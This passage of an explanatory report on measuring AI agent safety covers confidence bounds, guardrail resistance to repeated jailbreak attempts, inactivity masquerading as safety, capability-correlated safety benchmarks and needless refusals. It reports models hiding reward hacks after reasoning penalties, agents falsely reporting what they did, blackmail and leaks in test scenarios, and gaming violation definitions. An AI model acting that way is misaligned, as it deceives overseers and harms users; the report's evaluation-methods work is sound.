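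Harm in these tests meant a worse answer rather than a broken safety rule, but an approval process for safety could work the same way. It would also have to count the good changes it rejects. In one set of stored test cases, RAGWarrant's stricter selection rules blocked 66% of proposed changes and let through no recorded loss of quality, while choosing by cost alone let through a loss in 25% of cases. Krueger and colleagues say they have not worked out whether this much caution is worthwhile.

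### What the guarantees assume

All these bounds treat runs as independent. Suppose the invoice company made its 1,000 test runs by processing 40 invoices 25 times each. Those runs would contain less information than runs on 1,000 different invoices. The usual correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per invoice and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 1,000 runs are worth about 294. A's upper bound would rise from 1.7% to roughly 2.6%, above the budget. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a published bound.

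Evaluators also have to report what they counted. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 documentation that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged harmful. Kaur points out that the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses was harmful. Krueger and colleagues found a more extreme problem in their own early results, where one confidence interval had no width because the data repeated a single average instead of recording a result for each question.

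The violation labels must be correct too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, a language-model judge missed 44% of violations. If the invoice company's checks missed the same share, A's bound of 1.7% would cover only detected violations, and the bound for all violations would be 1.7%/0.56, or about 3.0%.

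Test tasks must also resemble the agent's real work. Suppose A makes a wrong payment on 0.5% of domestic invoices and 5.5% of foreign ones. If 10% of invoices are foreign, its overall rate is 1.0%. If the company expands abroad and foreign invoices rise to 40% of the total, the rate becomes 2.5%, even with the same agent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies similar guarantees for agents with dangerous capabilities, warns that such guarantees depend on assumptions audits do not test, including that results carry over to new conditions. A company therefore needs to repeat the test when its mix of invoices changes.

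Attackers break the assumptions deliberately, because they choose their inputs and can try again. If a guardrail misses 2% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Jawad and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the guardrail, counting an attack as successful if any of its reworded versions got through. With MIPROv2's prompt, the success rate reached 80% by 40 attempts. With CRISP's prompt for a 10% limit, it stayed at or below 7% through 100 attempts.

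That result is promising, but the test used only 30 attacks. The 7% is therefore two attacks, and the 95% upper bound is about 20%. The same prompt allowed only 58% of harmless texts on the ordinary test, so some of its resistance may come from blocking too much. Jawad and colleagues do not extend their guarantee to repeated attempts.

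## When the risk measure or the constraint is wrong

Running more trials makes a measured violation rate more precise, but it doesn't help if the rate measures the wrong thing. An agent can have a low rate because it rarely gets far enough into a task to do harm, or because training has taught it to stop mentioning what it does. A constraint can also be wrong because it blocks a lot of harmless work and prevents hardly any harm, and a team that removes it has made a real improvement.

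### Safety through inactivity

Configuration D of the invoice agent, which stops whenever it is unsure, has violations in only 4 of 1,000 runs, the fewest of the five configurations. It also completes about half as many tasks as A. Dividing the violations by completed tasks instead of runs removes most of D's lead:

| Configuration | Runs with a violation, per 1,000 runs | Runs with a violation, per 1,000 completed tasks |
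|---|---:|---:|
| D: stops whenever unsure | 4 | 10.0 |
| A: all checks on | 10 | 12.8 |
| E: approval only above a set amount | 30 | 38.0 |
| B: approval step removed | 60 | 70.6 |
| C: approval step and invoice checker removed | 150 | 170.5 |

Per run, A's violation rate is 2.5 times D's. Per completed task, it is only 1.3 times D's, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance, since D had just 4 violations. The per-task measure also has a weakness, because extra completed tasks can offset violations. If A completes 78 more invoices and makes one more wrong payment, its rate stays the same.

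The right measure for the company depends on what happens to the invoices the agent leaves unfinished. If clerks process them and pay a share e of them wrongly, then for every 1,000 invoices D leads to 4 + 600e wrong payments and A to 10 + 220e. D is safer only if e is below 6/380, or about 1.6%. If the clerks get 3% wrong, D leads to 22 wrong payments and A to about 17, so a company that looked only at the agent's own record would choose D and end up with more wrong payments.

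*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) measured how often agents obey the rules without getting the work done. It tested 16 AI systems on 555 business tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a simulated company database. Of these tasks, 165 include a prohibition, such as a tool the agent must not use or a record it must not change. The systems obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of their 2,640 attempts at these 165 tasks but met all the requirements in only 66.8%, so in 24.4% of attempts the agent broke no prohibition and still failed. Systems succeeded more often on tasks without prohibitions (82.1%), though those tasks may also have been easier in other ways.

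An agent may avoid a forbidden tool because it recognised the danger, because it failed to start the task, or because its software never offered it the tool. Banerjee and colleagues therefore check whether the agent can reach each forbidden tool. One system, Nemotron Super 3 120B, made the fewest tool calls, about two per task. It ranked 14th overall, and missing or incorrect actions accounted for 157 of its failures, the most for any system. Because it did so little, a high compliance rate would be weak evidence of good judgement. AgentBreeder's refusing configuration looked safe for much the same reason.

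### Counting the risks an agent never reached

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test that tracks this problem. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute ran it jointly on three unnamed models, using 12 routine tasks. Nobody attacks the agent in these tasks, but it comes across sensitive information as it works. For example, an agent has to prepare a new employee's handover from files that also contain a colleague's passwords and health details. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times per model.

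A language model judged each run against separate lists of criteria for correctness and safety. Some safety criteria can't be judged unless the agent completes an earlier step. For example, if an agent never sends a message, nobody can tell whether the message would have leaked anything. Baek and colleagues mark these criteria "NA", leave them out of the safety rate, and report how often this happens. The table shows the results for the six tasks designed in Korea, in the Korean environment. The last column, calculated from their counts, treats every untested criterion as met.

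| Model | Correctness criteria met | Safety criteria untested | Safety criteria met, untested left out | Safety criteria met, untested counted as met |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90.2% | 4.6% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| B | 84.5% | 8.6% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| C | 74.2% | 19.1% | 80.2% | 84.0% |

Model C failed to reach almost a fifth of the risks. Counting these as safe would put C nearly level with Model A, which completed far more of the work. Leaving them out is better but could still make C look safer than it is, because the risks it did reach may have been easier to handle.

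A model can score well on safety without being inactive. On the six tasks designed in Singapore and run in the Singapore environment, Model B was tested on all 290 safety criteria and met every one. In one of these tasks, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. On this task, Models A and C met every correctness criterion but fewer than half of the safety criteria. Model B met 96.7% of the correctness criteria and all the safety criteria, so it kept the requested information secret while still helping the customer.

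The share of untested criteria also depends on the environment. On those six tasks, it was at most 2.4% for any model in Singapore's environment, but between 5.5% and 12.8% in Korea's. Evaluators therefore need to report the share separately for each environment.

### Safety scores that track capability

A safety benchmark can also mislead if it mostly measures a model's capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this with 26 chat models, all now old. They combined the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as maths and general knowledge, into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best separated the models. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

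| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
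| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first three safety benchmarks track capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

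Suppose a team uses TruthfulQA to measure risk, then switches to a more capable model and removes the approval step at the same time. Task completion and the "safety" score would probably both rise, even though the agent could now make more wrong payments. Keeping the model fixed while changing the checks avoids mixing the effects of the two changes.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. Ren and colleagues object to presenting such gains as the result of safety work, and advise researchers to focus on problems that persist as models improve.

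The formula for a score can also determine whether it tracks capability. *Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. For answers given with confidence c, of which a share a are right, it equals

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time with a stated confidence of 80% scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time with a stated confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated but gets a worse score, 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure based on the first term alone.

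*Safety, or Just Capability?* found a similar difference within R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' runs as safe or unsafe. Across models from 2024 and 2025, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.76 with F1 scores on the "unsafe" label, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records the models recognised. Among the first nine models tested, the second correlation had been 0.85, so correlations from a handful of models are unreliable.

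More capable models also completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41, whereas the jailbreak correlations in *Safetywashing* were all negative. Whether more capable models are safer depends on the kind of harm and the models compared, so a team can't assume that a better model needs fewer checks.

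### Penalties that hide violations

A penalty can improve a risk measure without improving the behaviour it is meant to track. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through an unintended shortcut. If training penalises those signs, the model can learn to stop mentioning the shortcuts while still taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

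Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a drop of about 10%. On this rough calculation, the 61% drop in hacking-related words greatly overstates the fall in openly mentioned hacks, and the model may have used fewer of these words each time it described one. A team that measured hacking by counting these words would have reported a large improvement even though silent hacks had roughly quadrupled.

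In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training process, and hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though a single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Reasoning can also become misleading for other reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original version during training. The model learned to hack while its reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem.

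Agents' own accounts were also unreliable in Baek and colleagues' tests. In one run, a customer asked for a refund, and the agent noted that it must not reveal the company's internal warnings about that customer. It then revealed them and reported that it hadn't. In a flight-booking task, another agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that the browser had never shown, and added the flights to the user's calendar. Such cases are another reason to count violations from logged actions. Baek and colleagues also had people review a tenth of the runs, which is sensible because ShellBench's judge sometimes contradicted itself.

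Records of actions can still miss a violation if its definition has a gap. For the invoice agent, a payment above the purchase order's limit counts as a violation. An agent allowed to edit purchase orders could raise the limit and then pay, and the log would show no violation. An optimiser that penalises counted violations may well favour this behaviour. The company can guard against this with a separate check that is kept out of the optimiser's score, such as a monthly comparison of payments with goods received.

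### Needless refusals and false alarms

A *needless refusal* happens when a model declines a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one. This denies the user help without making anyone safer, as when a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Agents have the same problem when a check holds back a legitimate payment, or when an overcautious model won't open a file it needs.

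The benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench measure needless refusals of single prompts. Evaluators need to compare the refusal rate on harmless requests with the rate on harmful ones, because an overall rate mixes the two. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and both have an overall refusal rate of 50%. The first refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones. The second refuses half of each kind, so it needlessly refuses 50 harmless requests and helps with 50 harmful ones.

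R-Judge shows how a score can reward suspicion. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a judge that labels every record "unsafe" finds all the unsafe ones, and a share π of its labels are right. Its F1 score is therefore

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so a judge that labels every record "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* scored lower than that, though all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. The model o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702. A better measure for this purpose is the average of two shares, the unsafe records labelled unsafe and the harmless records labelled harmless. A judge that labels everything "unsafe" gets 50% on this measure.

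In the same study, GPT-4.1 recognised 61% of the harmless records as harmless, Claude 3 Haiku 40% and Llama 3.1 8B only 4%. A company that used Llama 3.1 8B to check its agent's actions would probably get constant false alarms. Yet of the 18 models in the main comparison, this model had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. A failed attempt counts as safe on AgentHarm, so a model can score well by refusing or by being bad at the task.

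Models can avoid harmful tasks without mistaking many harmless records for dangerous ones. Among the first seven models tested, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to recognise fewer harmless records as harmless, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. That figure is still uncertain, since it ranges from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

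Safety training can nevertheless cause many needless refusals. One model trained by Sun and colleagues refused almost half of harmless requests. A developer would have good reason to restore some of that lost usefulness, as long as the model still refused harmful requests.

### When removing a constraint is justified

Suppose the invoice company has another rule, which holds back any invoice for the same amount as an earlier one from the same supplier. The rule is meant to catch duplicates, but it also catches monthly rent. Of 1,000 invoices, it holds back 60, and a clerk finds that all 60 are legitimate.

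If checking a held invoice costs $50 in staff time and a wrong payment costs $500, the rule is worth keeping only if more than 10% of the invoices it holds would have led to a wrong payment. With no wrong payments among 60, the 95% upper bound is 4.9%, so the company can reasonably remove the rule. The same test gives a different answer for the approval step:

| Per 1,000 invoices | Removing the same-amount rule | Removing the approval step |
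|---|---:|---:|
| Extra tasks completed | up to 60 | 70 |
| Extra runs with a violation | none seen, at most about 3 | 50 |
| Staff time saved, at $50 each | up to $3,000 | $3,500 |
| Added losses, at $500 each | at most about $1,500 | $25,000 |

A team that looked only at completed tasks would see almost no difference between these two changes.

The severity of the harm affects how much evidence the company needs. If a wrong payment costs $5,000, the rule is worth keeping when more than 1% of held invoices would have led to a wrong payment. Sixty legitimate invoices are too few to rule out a rate that high, and the company would need about 300. It would need more if most of the held invoices came from a few landlords, because repeated bills from the same landlord are not independent evidence. The company should also list the added violations by severity.

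A constraint's record can make it look less useful than it is. The invoice checker may stop real duplicates before they reach the same-amount rule, so the rule looks useless only as long as the checker is in place. Fraudsters may also avoid sending repeat invoices because they know about the rule. The company can test for the first problem by running planted duplicates through a sandbox with the rule on and off, and repeating the test whenever it changes the checker. To test for the second, it has to remove the rule and watch for new fraud, since past invoices can't show how people would respond.

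The company should also ask who the added violations harm. A wrong payment mostly hurts the company, but in many of the tasks from Singapore and Korea, the harm falls on others. An agent might post a customer's phone number to a delivery partner or reveal a supplier's prices. If a leak costs the company nothing, counting only the company's losses will make it look worthwhile to remove any check that slows the agent down, however much the customer loses. The calculation has to include the customer's loss, and someone who represents customers should be able to challenge the estimate.

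Needless constraints can hurt outsiders too. A landlord may wait for rent while a clerk checks a legitimate invoice, and a security researcher may lose a tool because a model treats authorised work as an attack. The people who gain when a constraint is removed are often not the ones who bear the added risk, so adding up the effects on everyone can hide a large loss for a few.

The company may be able to narrow a rule instead of removing it. For example, it could exempt regular bills from the same-amount rule but still hold other matching invoices. A narrower rule also needs testing. Configuration E, which narrows the approval step, gains little over A and has three times as many violations.
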